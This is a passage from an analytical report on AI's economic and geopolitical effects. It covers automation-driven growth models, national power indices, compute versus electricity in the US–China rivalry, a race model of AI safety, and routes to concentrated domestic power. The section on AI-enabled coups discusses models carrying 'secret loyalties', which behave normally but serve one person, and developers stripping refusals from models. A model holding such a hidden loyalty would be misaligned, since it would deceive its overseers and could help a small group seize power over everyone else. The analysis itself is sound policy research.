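The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They therefore added three assumptions that should slow growth: companies gain only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks are automated cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and exceeded 30% around full automation.

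This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Investors in the simulation may doubt that full automation is possible, but the model is built so that it is. The three changes can delay full automation but not prevent it, and growth is fastest near that point. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about an economy in which AI stays unable to do some important tasks.

The model's investment figures are further from reality. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The reasoning is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating all their work six months sooner would be worth roughly $25 trillion. Adding investors' doubts and the limited returns to research lowers the figure only to about 15% of world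 output. Potlogea and Ho can't say which of several explanations accounts for the gap, but they suggest that current investment may be too low. They also accept that investors may see something the model gets wrong.

In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says the results aren't its forecasts and the model is more useful for general patterns than for specific numbers. Potlogea and Ho conclude that there is no justification for being very confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible. The simulations support that conclusion better than they support any particular growth rate.

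The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, praised the model for separating better software from better hardware and for including limits on AI. He recommended publication, but had several criticisms:

- The way people and AI depend on each other is fixed by ρ, although it will probably change. An AI that now does routine work for an expert might later supervise or replace that expert.
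- New kinds of work may appear as AI takes over old ones, and GATE has none.
- GATE assumes that larger models can do hard tasks with less inference compute, yet the largest models usually charge the highest price per token. The assumption could still hold if they need fewer tokens, but the paper needed to show this.
- AI research may cause harm that companies don't pay for, so it isn't obvious that they invest too little.

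The first of these matters most for the growth results, because ρ determines how much the remaining human tasks hold the economy back.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Economists' main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that tasks AI can't do will limit output. They often call this a Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. If AI writes a drug company's research papers in seconds but patients still need two years to complete a trial, the company can't bring out drugs much faster. According to Potlogea and Ho, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

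GATE's own formula shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose AI can do a share f of tasks, and its labour on them is unlimited. With a negative ρ, those tasks drop out of the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks, which each get 1/(1 − f) times as many people. Total work W can then rise at most by a factor of

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

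GATE's default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to a σ of 0.61. The table compares it with a much stricter value.

| Tasks AI can do | Most that W can rise, σ = 0.2 | Most that W can rise, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| 50% | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 90% | 18× | about 350× |
| 99% | 316× | about 120,000× |

A 2.5-fold rise equals five years of growth at 20%, if machines and buildings increase at the same rate. So GATE's fast growth at 30% automation is compatible with a strong bottleneck, but it can't last long unless AI also learns to do more tasks. With σ at 0.2, the same automation would allow less than two and a half years of such growth. If people couldn't switch tasks at all, the limits at 30% automation would fall to 1.7-fold with σ at 0.61 and 1.1-fold with σ at 0.2.

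Bottlenecks thus limit how much an economy can gain from each stage of automation. Whether they rule out explosive growth depends on how quickly AI moves from one stage to the next, and on whether people can and will hand over the last tasks. GATE treats physical and mental tasks alike, so it has no separate delay for building robots. It also doesn't account for the time companies take to adopt new technology.

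Other omissions make the model's estimates too conservative. It leaves out general productivity growth. AI in the model also can't take over research, so the feedback described in the previous section is mostly missing.

### Evidence from companies

In GATE, f is the share of tasks AI can do, which may be much larger than the share it actually does. Evidence from companies therefore tests the whole process, including adoption, not just f.

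Anthropic is the best-documented example. Its reported gains shrink as the measure gets closer to the final product: eightfold for lines of code, fourfold for staff's estimates of their own productivity, and no sustained doubling for the pace of AI progress. Bottlenecks would produce this pattern. For example, if writing code took half of a project's time (an assumed share) and now takes an eighth as long, while everything else takes as long as before, the project gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Limited compute for experiments could also explain the gap.

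Use of AI can also grow much faster than its contribution. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, but nobody suggests that their research output has grown as fast. In mathematics, 25% of new preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

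AI already has a measurable effect on the wider economy, though mostly through investment. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. This money paid for data centres, chips and software, so it would count towards growth even if the finished systems never did any useful work.

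Profits can fail to reflect productivity gains from AI, although they seem a better test because customers have to pay for the result. If every company in an industry uses the same AI tools, competition can force them all to lower their prices. Output per worker could then rise a great deal without raising profits, and customers would get the benefit.

### Who earns the income

GATE has one planner and one typical household, so it can't show who would gain. That depends mainly on what is scarce. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and does 1.1 hours of acceptable work in that time. An hour of work then costs about $1.80, compared with the $30 a person would charge.

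| Situation | Price of an hour's work | Who gets most of the $28 difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips and several equally good models | About $2 | Users |
| Plenty of chips but only one model that can do the job | Up to $30 | The model's developer |
| Several equally good models but too few chips | Up to $30 | Owners of the chips |

In the last case, developers would bid against one another until the chip rented for about $33 an hour. Chips seem to be scarce now, since Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers that rent their chips already pay a great deal for them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and that this spending is growing fourfold annually, compared with threefold for OpenAI. A company such as Google, which owns chips and develops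 models, could profit in either of the last two cases.

Competition from models a few months behind limits what a developer can charge, except for work that only the best model can do. Golub points out that companies may overinvest because they hope to win a market where one company takes nearly everything. If several do this and none wins, users get cheap AI labour and the investors bear the losses.

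Workers' income depends on the same elasticity that limits growth. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, and each of those gets 100 times as much work as each task still done by people. If markets pay for each task according to what it adds to output, the human tasks' share of all payments for work is

1 / (1 + 100^ρ)

With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, people doing the remaining tasks receive 95% of the total, because AI work is so plentiful that an extra hour of it is worth very little. With σ at 2, a value GATE excludes, ρ is 0.5 and their share is 9%. An economy with strong bottlenecks would grow more slowly, but people who could still do the scarce tasks would be very well paid. Those who couldn't move to these tasks would have to compete with AI at its price.

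Full automation removes this protection. If AI could do every task and there were 100 AI workers for each person, people would receive about 1% of all payments for work, and the rest would go to the owners of chips and models. GATE's output formula implies that if machines and buildings had also increased 101-fold and land didn't matter, the economy would be 101 times as large but wages would be about the same as before automation. If machines and buildings had grown by less, wages would be lower.

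## From AI resources to power between states

A government can tax the income from AI labour and spend the revenue on weapons or aid, or it can threaten to cut off foreign customers who depend on its AI. How much this helps it influence other governments depends on how well resources translate into power in general. Political scientists have studied that question for decades, using wars and disputes that did not involve AI, and have found a fairly weak link.

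### Indices of national power

The standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Researchers assembled the first data for it in the 1960s, for the major powers only. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers all states from 1816 to 2022. It uses six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. A country's score is the average of its six world shares:

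CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A country with a score of 1 would have all the world's soldiers, steel, energy and people, according to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*.

CINC favours populous industrial countries because two of its six indicators count people and another measures steel production. In 2012 China scored about 0.22 and the United States about 0.14. AI compute affects the score only indirectly, for example through the electricity it uses. Adding each country's share of AI compute (72% for the United States and 10% for China) as a seventh, equally weighted indicator would give the United States a score of 0.22 and China 0.20. The United States would rank above China at any compute weight above about 11%, but the index gives no basis for choosing that weight.

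Beckley's *The Power of Nations* proposes a simpler measure of power, a country's output multiplied by its output per person. A poor country with a huge population needs most of its output to feed, govern and police its own people, so it has less left to use abroad. A country of a billion people producing $1,000 each has the same total output as one of 50 million people producing $20,000 each, but by this measure the second is 20 times as powerful. Britain won both Opium Wars even though China's economy was larger at the time.

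At market exchange rates, the US economy is about 1.6 times the size of China's and output per person is about 6.4 times as high, so Beckley's measure gives the United States roughly ten times China's power. Adjusting for lower prices in China reduces the ratio to a little over two to one. The measure is also very sensitive to AI labour, which raises output without adding people. If a country's output doubles and its population stays the same, its score quadruples.

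*Relative National Power Codebook* (Moyer, Markle and colleagues, 2024) describes further indices, some of which include diplomatic ties and alliances. These indices are used in forecasts for 188 countries up to 2100. More detail doesn't necessarily help, since according to *What Is Power* (The American Interest, 2009), complex indices almost always rank countries in the same order as a single figure such as output, military spending or energy use.

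### How well the indices predict outcomes

The American Interest cites a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with greater military strength and population won 71% of the time. The weaker side won, or at least did not lose, the other 29%, and many of those wars involved guerrilla tactics or insurgency.

Predictions are worse for smaller disputes. Correlates of War's *Data Sets* include every case from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a short summary of research by others, reports that the usual ratio of two countries' capabilities predicts how disputes end no better than random guessing. Many disputes end without a clear winner, and a ratio of resources is badly suited to predicting that outcome. Researchers got better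 predictions from the same data by using machine learning to choose how to combine the indicators, so the poor predictions are partly due to the formula rather than the resources.

Beckley found that his measure identified the winners of past wars and disputes more often than CINC or total output did, which is a reason to prefer it for comparing countries as a whole. But none of those wars or disputes involved a country that was far ahead in AI and behind in population or steel.

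### The contest success function

Economists who model wars, lawsuits and lobbying often convert resources into a chance of winning with a formula called the contest success function:

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

A and B are the two sides' resources, and p is the probability that the first side wins. The exponent m measures how decisive resources are. If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning regardless of resources, while if m is very large, the side with more resources almost always wins, even when its lead is slight.

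The table applies the formula to the US and Chinese shares of AI compute. The last column doubles China's share.

| m | US chance of prevailing, 72 against 10 | US chance of prevailing, 72 against 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The choice of m changes the result more than a doubling of China's compute does. To estimate m, a researcher needs many contests with known resources and outcomes, because

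m = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln(A / B)

If the stronger side in Arreguín-Toft's wars usually had twice the resources of the weaker, its 71% success rate would imply an m of 1.3. If it usually had ten times the resources, m would be only 0.4. Both values would describe wars fought with soldiers and ships. There is no record of contests that countries fought mainly with AI, so nobody can estimate m for compute, and without m the formula can't show how much compute matters.

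It also requires a decision about what to count, and much of the disagreement about AI and national power is about how much weight to give compute. Suppose a country's strength is compute^w × manufacturing^(1−w), where w is the weight of compute. China's factories produce about twice as much as America's. With m at 1, the US chance of prevailing is 88% if only compute counts, 65% if the two count equally and 40% if w is 0.1. The two countries are equally strong when w is about 0.26.

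### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not need to win any contest if its economy became much larger than everyone else's combined. Forethought set out this possibility in 2025. In the simplest version, the leading country grows at a rate x and the rest of the world at a rate y. Each year, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's rises by a factor of

(1 + x) / (1 + y)

Take a country with 25% of world output, close to the US share. Its ratio to the rest is 1 to 3. To have 90% of world output, it needs a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times as high. If it grows by 30% a year and everyone else by 3%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.26 a year, and

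years = ln 27 / ln 1.26 ≈ 14

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |

The weakest assumption is that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% for 14 years. If other countries copied the leader's AI and then grew at the same rate, the leader's share would stop rising. Its share would peak at 30% with a delay of 13 months, the lead implied by a 16-fold compute advantage, and at 40% with a delay of three years. So at steady growth, a country with a lead of the usual size would fall far short of dominating the world economy.

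Forethought's argument is stronger if growth accelerates. Suppose one economy doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, and a second, starting at the same size, follows the same path a year later. When the first has quadrupled, it is twice as large as the second. Ten and a half months later, it is 32 times its original size and almost nine times as large as the second. Such acceleration depends on the feedback from AI research and automation, and nobody has shown that it will happen.

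Other things could stop the process too:

- **Resources.** In 14 years at 30%, the leader's economy grows about 40-fold. A country that now uses a sixth of the world's energy would need nearly seven times the present world total if its energy use grew in proportion. It could use energy more efficiently, but it would still need land, minerals and waste heat that the air and oceans could absorb.
- **Trade.** The leader would have to buy some of these resources abroad. The scarcer they became, the more it would pay, which would pass part of its growth on to the sellers. An abundance of AI services would also lower their price, so the leader's share of world output by value would rise more slowly than its share by volume.
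- **Military response.** Countries that expected to be powerless within a decade would have a reason to act while they still could, by forming an alliance, sabotaging data centres or attacking them.

Clancy and Naugle report that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. A month later Iran threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. It did not carry out the threat, but a long-range drone costs very little compared with the chips in such a data centre.

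### Racing and safety

A race for AI also affects how careful the competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s finishes first.

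A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 in skill, e is 1, and all this is public. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can choose slightly less than 0.3 and finish first. A 30% chance of a safe victory is better for the follower than certain defeat, so it takes the gamble. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. For a lead of Δ, that happens at

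s = Δ / e

or at 1 if Δ is larger than e. Here the leader chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, it would choose 0.4, and if e were 0.2, it could take every precaution.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster because the two most skilled teams tend to be closer in skill. If skill is random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the average risk rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the risk grows as teams learn more about one another's progress, and even about their own.

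These percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single race with a single prize, and every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Real developers release many models, can learn from accidents short of a disaster, and may find that customers prefer a reliable product. The model is useful for its explanation of why a small lead is dangerous, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

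Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar argument about the United States and China. If Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the tighter export controls it recommends.

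The race model only partly supports this proposal. In the formula s = Δ/e, halving enmity (e) increases safety as much as doubling the lead. Cutting off China's chips to widen the lead could also raise enmity, which would reduce or cancel the gain in safety. Anthropic instead expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety when it is far behind. The model can't settle this because it treats enmity as fixed.

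### The case that compute decides

The AI Futures Project takes the strongest position on compute. It expected the United States to keep about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips through 2027 and China about 15%. In its view, the share that a single project can use matters most. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world total, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, that is a lead of two to three months, slightly less than the three to six months in the scenario.

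Its forecasters doubt that China's larger pool of scientists could make up the difference. They estimate that increasing research staff 1,000-fold, with every new researcher as good as the best people alive, would speed up progress only 25-fold because experiments need compute. They conclude that a two- to fourfold advantage in talent barely matters. But if speed rises as a constant power of staff numbers, the same estimate implies that four times as many researchers would make progress up to 1.9 times as fast, which is not negligible compared with a twofold compute advantage. The true figure would be lower because the 25-fold estimate also assumes a large increase in researcher quality.

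The AI Futures Project's case for compute, made in defense of its own scenario, depends partly on the decisive period coming early. The group agrees that if that period comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, China will be in a strong position, with more electricity and perhaps its own advanced chips.

Anthropic likewise calls compute the most important input, and argues that talent, data and good algorithms are of no use without enough of it. It expects governments to be able to use new military capabilities, such as finding software flaws or directing drone swarms, within weeks of getting them. To illustrate the benefit of early access, it reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with the help of Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look good. The example also concerns defence by a single software project, which can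 publish a fix as soon as it is ready, whereas an army would have to test a new weapon, buy it in quantity and train people to use it.

In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China's models are still slightly behind, but China uses them more widely in its economy and armed forces, sells cheap AI services to much of the world, and shifts the balance of power in its favour. If this is possible, it weakens the claim that having the best model is enough to decide which states gain power.

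### Total deployment

RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, argues in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that countries should be compared by their compute capacity rather than by the quality of their best models. It likens compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many of them. China can put enough compute into one project to train a competitive model, while lacking the capacity to run it for a whole economy, support many developers or serve customers abroad.

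The commentary puts the US share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%, and concludes that the United States could deploy roughly ten times as many AI workers, though those shares give a ratio of 6.4. It also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but they trailed by about seven months on average. Its main argument still holds, because total deployment would matter even more if the models were equally good.

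How much AI labour adds to national strength depends on how many people a country already has. Suppose the United States had 72% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and China had 10%, and each could do the work of 4.5 people. The United States would gain about 52 million workers and China about 7 million. With human workforces of roughly 170 million and 740 million, China would still have more than three times as many workers, counting humans and AI together. If both AI workforces grew 13-fold, the totals would be about equal. Capacity for AI agents has recently grown 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate 13-fold growth would take less than two years.

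This comparison is crude because it counts a farm worker and a software agent as equals and assumes that companies have work for every chip. Still, it shows why RAND's argument is weak as a description of the present balance but could soon become strong. The argument depends on companies and public agencies using the capacity, and a country with fewer chips could make up part of the difference by using them better.

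### Electricity and factories

China's main physical advantage is electricity. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world total and 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has. In advanced economies, new transmission lines can take four to eight years, and waiting times for critical grid equipment have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some of them from China.

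Tian and Wen quote several people who consider this a serious threat to the American lead. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap", and Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. Both run or rent huge data centres and would gain from faster approval of new power plants.

AI's demand for electricity is still fairly small compared with total US generation. OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, if all the AI chips in the world, equivalent to 16 million H100s, were in the United States and ran all year, they would use about 150 billion kilowatt-hours, around 3.5% of US generation. So the AI Futures Project is probably right that chips limit China more than electricity limits the United States in the short run. But if compute tripled every year and became no more efficient, that share would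 pass 30% after two years. Local shortages appear much sooner, because a data centre needs its power at one site.

Cheap electricity also makes inferior chips more useful. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and more energy, to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. China can supply the energy more easily than the extra chips, which its factories struggle to produce.

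Manufacturing also matters, because an AI system can design a drone or a drug but somebody has to make it, and a war uses up equipment quickly. Until AI-run robots can build and run factories, the country with more factories has an advantage that compute doesn't replace. The AI Futures and Anthropic arguments imply a weight for compute well above 0.26, the weight at which the two countries were equal in the earlier example. People who stress industry give compute less weight. Historical data can't determine the right weight, because until recently no country had enough AI compute for its effect on power to be measurable.

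### A structural model

In Clancy and Naugle's diagram, a shortage of any one input can stall growth, so they do not assign weights to the inputs. Each shortage prompts investment, which relieves it after a delay. They expect each country's AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and levelling off when domestic inputs run short. Foreign chips, models or staff can prolong the rise.

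One proposed measure of national power is based on a comparison between AI and air power. An air force with a few modern aircraft can beat one with many old ones, but it also needs airfields, spare parts and pilots, and a country that buys its aircraft abroad depends on the seller. The measure therefore supplements total compute with three counts of a country's leading models, covering the newest generation, the last three generations, and all generations. It takes into account both the best model and total capacity, but includes no rule for trading one off against the other.

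Clancy and Naugle include propaganda that encourages local opposition to data centres and power lines among the ways to damage a rival's inputs. They work at laboratories that serve US defence and intelligence, where analysis usually starts from rivalry between states. Their model is useful for finding weak points, but it assumes the link from AI to national power without providing evidence for it.

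### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons set a limit on what any of these advantages could achieve. The contest success function gives the chance of winning, but a government deciding whether to attack a nuclear power also has to consider what happens if it wins and the loser retaliates. Let G be the gain from victory, L the loss from retaliation and q the probability that retaliation succeeds. An attack is worthwhile only if

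p × G > q × L

If L is 50 times G, even a country with a 98% chance of winning should attack only if q is below 2%. If L is the destruction of several cities, the ratio is probably higher than 50.

A large lead in AI could weaken deterrence only by making q very small, for instance by finding hidden submarines and mobile missiles, disabling command systems or improving missile defence. The attacker would need an extremely high success rate. If a country has 200 missiles and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is only 13%. At 99.9% it is 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance of retaliation. The attacker also couldn't test its methods under real conditions. But the missiles' chances of survival may not be independent, since a single cyberattack on their command system might stop them all.

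A country that feared losing its deterrent would have time to respond unless AI advanced extremely fast. It could build more missiles or hide them better. It could prepare to launch them at the first warning, but that would make an accidental war more likely. It might also threaten to attack the leading country's data centres before the lead became decisive.

Nuclear deterrence protects against invasion and other extreme threats, but much less against ordinary pressure. If the United States refused to sell China chips or won over its customers in other countries, China could not credibly threaten nuclear war in response. An advantage in AI could therefore give a country a lot of power over trade, technology and the choices of smaller states, but almost none over whether a nuclear rival survives.

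## From AI resources to power within a society

Within a country, citizens have no nuclear deterrent against their own government or a dominant company. They rely on laws, elections, the ability to take their business elsewhere, and powerful people's need for their work. AI could weaken each of these protections, and the companies that sell it may already have few competitors.

### Why there are few suppliers

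Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal, but each extra use of it costs little. If training costs F, each use costs v, and a company sells q uses, then

average cost = F/q + v

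The table assumes that training costs $1 billion, and compares a large supplier that sells 10 billion tasks with a small one that sells 1 billion.

| Task | Running cost (v) | Large supplier's average cost | Small supplier's average cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | $0.01 | $0.11 | $1.01 | 9.2 |
| Long chain of reasoning | $0.20 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 4.0 |
| An hour's work by an agent | $2.00 | $2.10 | $3.00 | 1.4 |

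Vipra and Korinek wrote about chatbots that gave short answers. Now that models use far more compute per task, running costs matter more and size is less of an advantage. But companies have to pay for training again every few months to keep up, which still shuts out most competitors.

Large suppliers have other advantages too. One company can develop several models more cheaply than several companies can develop one each, early leaders attract customers, and skilled researchers, data and chips are all scarce. But anyone can run an open-weight model, the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly, and customers who use a model over the internet can often switch by changing a few lines of code. In May 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier against competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed about the best models but expected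 intense competition among less capable ones.

Their prediction has been fairly accurate. At the end of 2025, five American developers each used between 4% and 11% of the world's AI compute, and open-weight models were a few months behind. The frontier is therefore an oligopoly, which their analysis allowed for, rather than a monopoly.

A small number of suppliers doesn't prove that any of them has much market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient companies can win a large share of a market without weakening competition. A better test of market power is whether a supplier could raise its prices without losing many customers, which is likely only if it has no rival for a particular job.

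Charging high prices is also different from having political power. Vipra and Korinek think a dominant developer could gain political power mainly by expanding into the industries that depend on its model or by gaining influence over its regulators. They also see an advantage in concentration, because companies under less competitive pressure may spend more on safety.

Universities could provide an independent check on these companies, but they have much less compute. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones, and the gap is probably wider now. A university with 1,000 H100s would have about 1/1,700 of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year,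 the lead formula gives a lag of almost three years. Academics can still study open-weight models in detail, but they need a company's permission to examine the inner workings of its closed models.

### Replacing people's cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe a more direct route to power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a small group could seize power without them. According to *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. The argument needs five premises:

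1. Seizing or keeping power takes the cooperation of many people.
2. The possibility that they will refuse is a real check.
3. AI can replace them.
4. The AI will obey whoever controls it.
5. A small group can get control of enough AI before anyone stops it.

**The need for cooperation** is the best supported of these. No ruler has ever policed a country alone. The more people a plot requires, the less likely it is that all of them will agree to take part. If it needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 12%. If machines replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to 59%.

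Refusal to follow orders has a mixed record. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders went ahead. Officers also tend to join the side they expect to win, so their decisions are not independent. Refusal is therefore a less reliable check than the calculation suggests, and removing it would make less difference than the calculation suggests.

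AI is still far from **replacing** people in most of the jobs a coup involves. The best AI agent produces acceptable work on about one in six freelance projects, and a coup also needs somebody to hold buildings and guard prisoners. AI is much more capable at cyberattacks. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its Mythos 5 model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Plotters might gain a lot from that skill, but they would still need people for the other jobs.

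An AI system's **obedience** depends on who trains and runs it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so AI could in principle refuse to help with a coup, but developers can also remove those refusals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, but the company gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards so that selected partners could use it for cyber defence. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where a model behaves normally but serves one person when it matters. If a developer can't control its own models, they might not obey people plotting a coup either.

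A company would struggle to achieve exclusive control while its competitors are only a few months behind. Rapid acceleration in AI research could give the company a much larger technical lead. A head of state might not need such a lead, because a government could order companies to hand over their best systems and forbid anyone else to use them.

The argument is therefore a poor description of any country in 2026, but it is a good reason to decide who controls military and police AI before these systems can replace people. Its weakest premise, the one about replacement, is also the one that AI progress affects most directly.

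### Income without taxpayers

Rulers also need people to pay taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future in which AI produces most income with today's rentier states, which live mainly on money from a natural resource. Rentier governments often do less for ordinary citizens than governments of countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same incentive to neglect people, because educating them or keeping them healthy would no longer bring much return.

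Studies of oil states support part of this comparison. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and spend more on security forces. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as their resource income rose. So countries that produce oil may have been less democratic for other reasons.

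Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had previously run. If they are right, the harm depends on how much of the income goes straight to the government. Income from AI now goes mostly to private companies, and the US federal government still gets over 80% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. A state that owned the data centres, or took most of their profits, would be closer to the oil states in these studies.

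Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large resource income. However, Norway still needs its people to work.

AI is also a less secure source of income than an oil field. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and a competitor can train a better model at any time. The owner has to keep investing, which requires engineers, builders and suppliers. These people keep their leverage only as long as AI can't do their jobs too, and there may be far fewer of them than there are taxpayers today.

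### Gradual disempowerment

Ordinary people could also lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. As AI takes over more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

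For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Most people can influence what companies produce because they earn wages and spend them. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, so its competitors have to follow. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the switch to AI more likely. Regulation can add to the pressure, since minimum wage and safety rules apply to human employees but not to software.

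Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have little say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Wages could rise for a while before they collapsed, so good pay would not be a reliable sign that workers were safe.

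The same could happen in culture and government. AI companions, news summaries and entertainment might come to shape people's opinions more than other people do. Historically, governments needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that got its money from AI and its security from machines would have much less reason to do either.

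Each change makes the others harder to resist. For instance, if voters ask the government to protect their jobs, AI companies can use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account contains only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who expect to lose their jobs may strike, form political parties or demand bans, possibly before AI can replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than its arrival, a social singularity.

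The objection is convincing against any prediction of a smooth decline, because resistance has often changed how societies use technology. But people can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them, so acting early matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### A bargaining model

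All three arguments assume that rulers give citizens a share of output because they need something from them. Drago and Laine argue that people have bargaining power because leaders can't have an economy or an army without them. A simple model shows how this bargaining power could change.

Suppose a country's output is 1 and its citizens can refuse to work. If they refuse, the country loses a share s of its output, the ruler keeps the remaining 1 − s, and the citizens get nothing. If they reach an agreement with the ruler, the country keeps s and the citizens get a fraction β of it, so their share of output is β × s.

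The ruler could instead force people to work, at a cost of r. This cost covers soldiers, police and the risk that they will refuse orders. A ruler who could pay r to get everything else would never offer citizens more than r, so their share is

x = min(β × s, r)

The table sets β at 0.5. The 60% in the first row is the US labour share, used here as a rough value for s.

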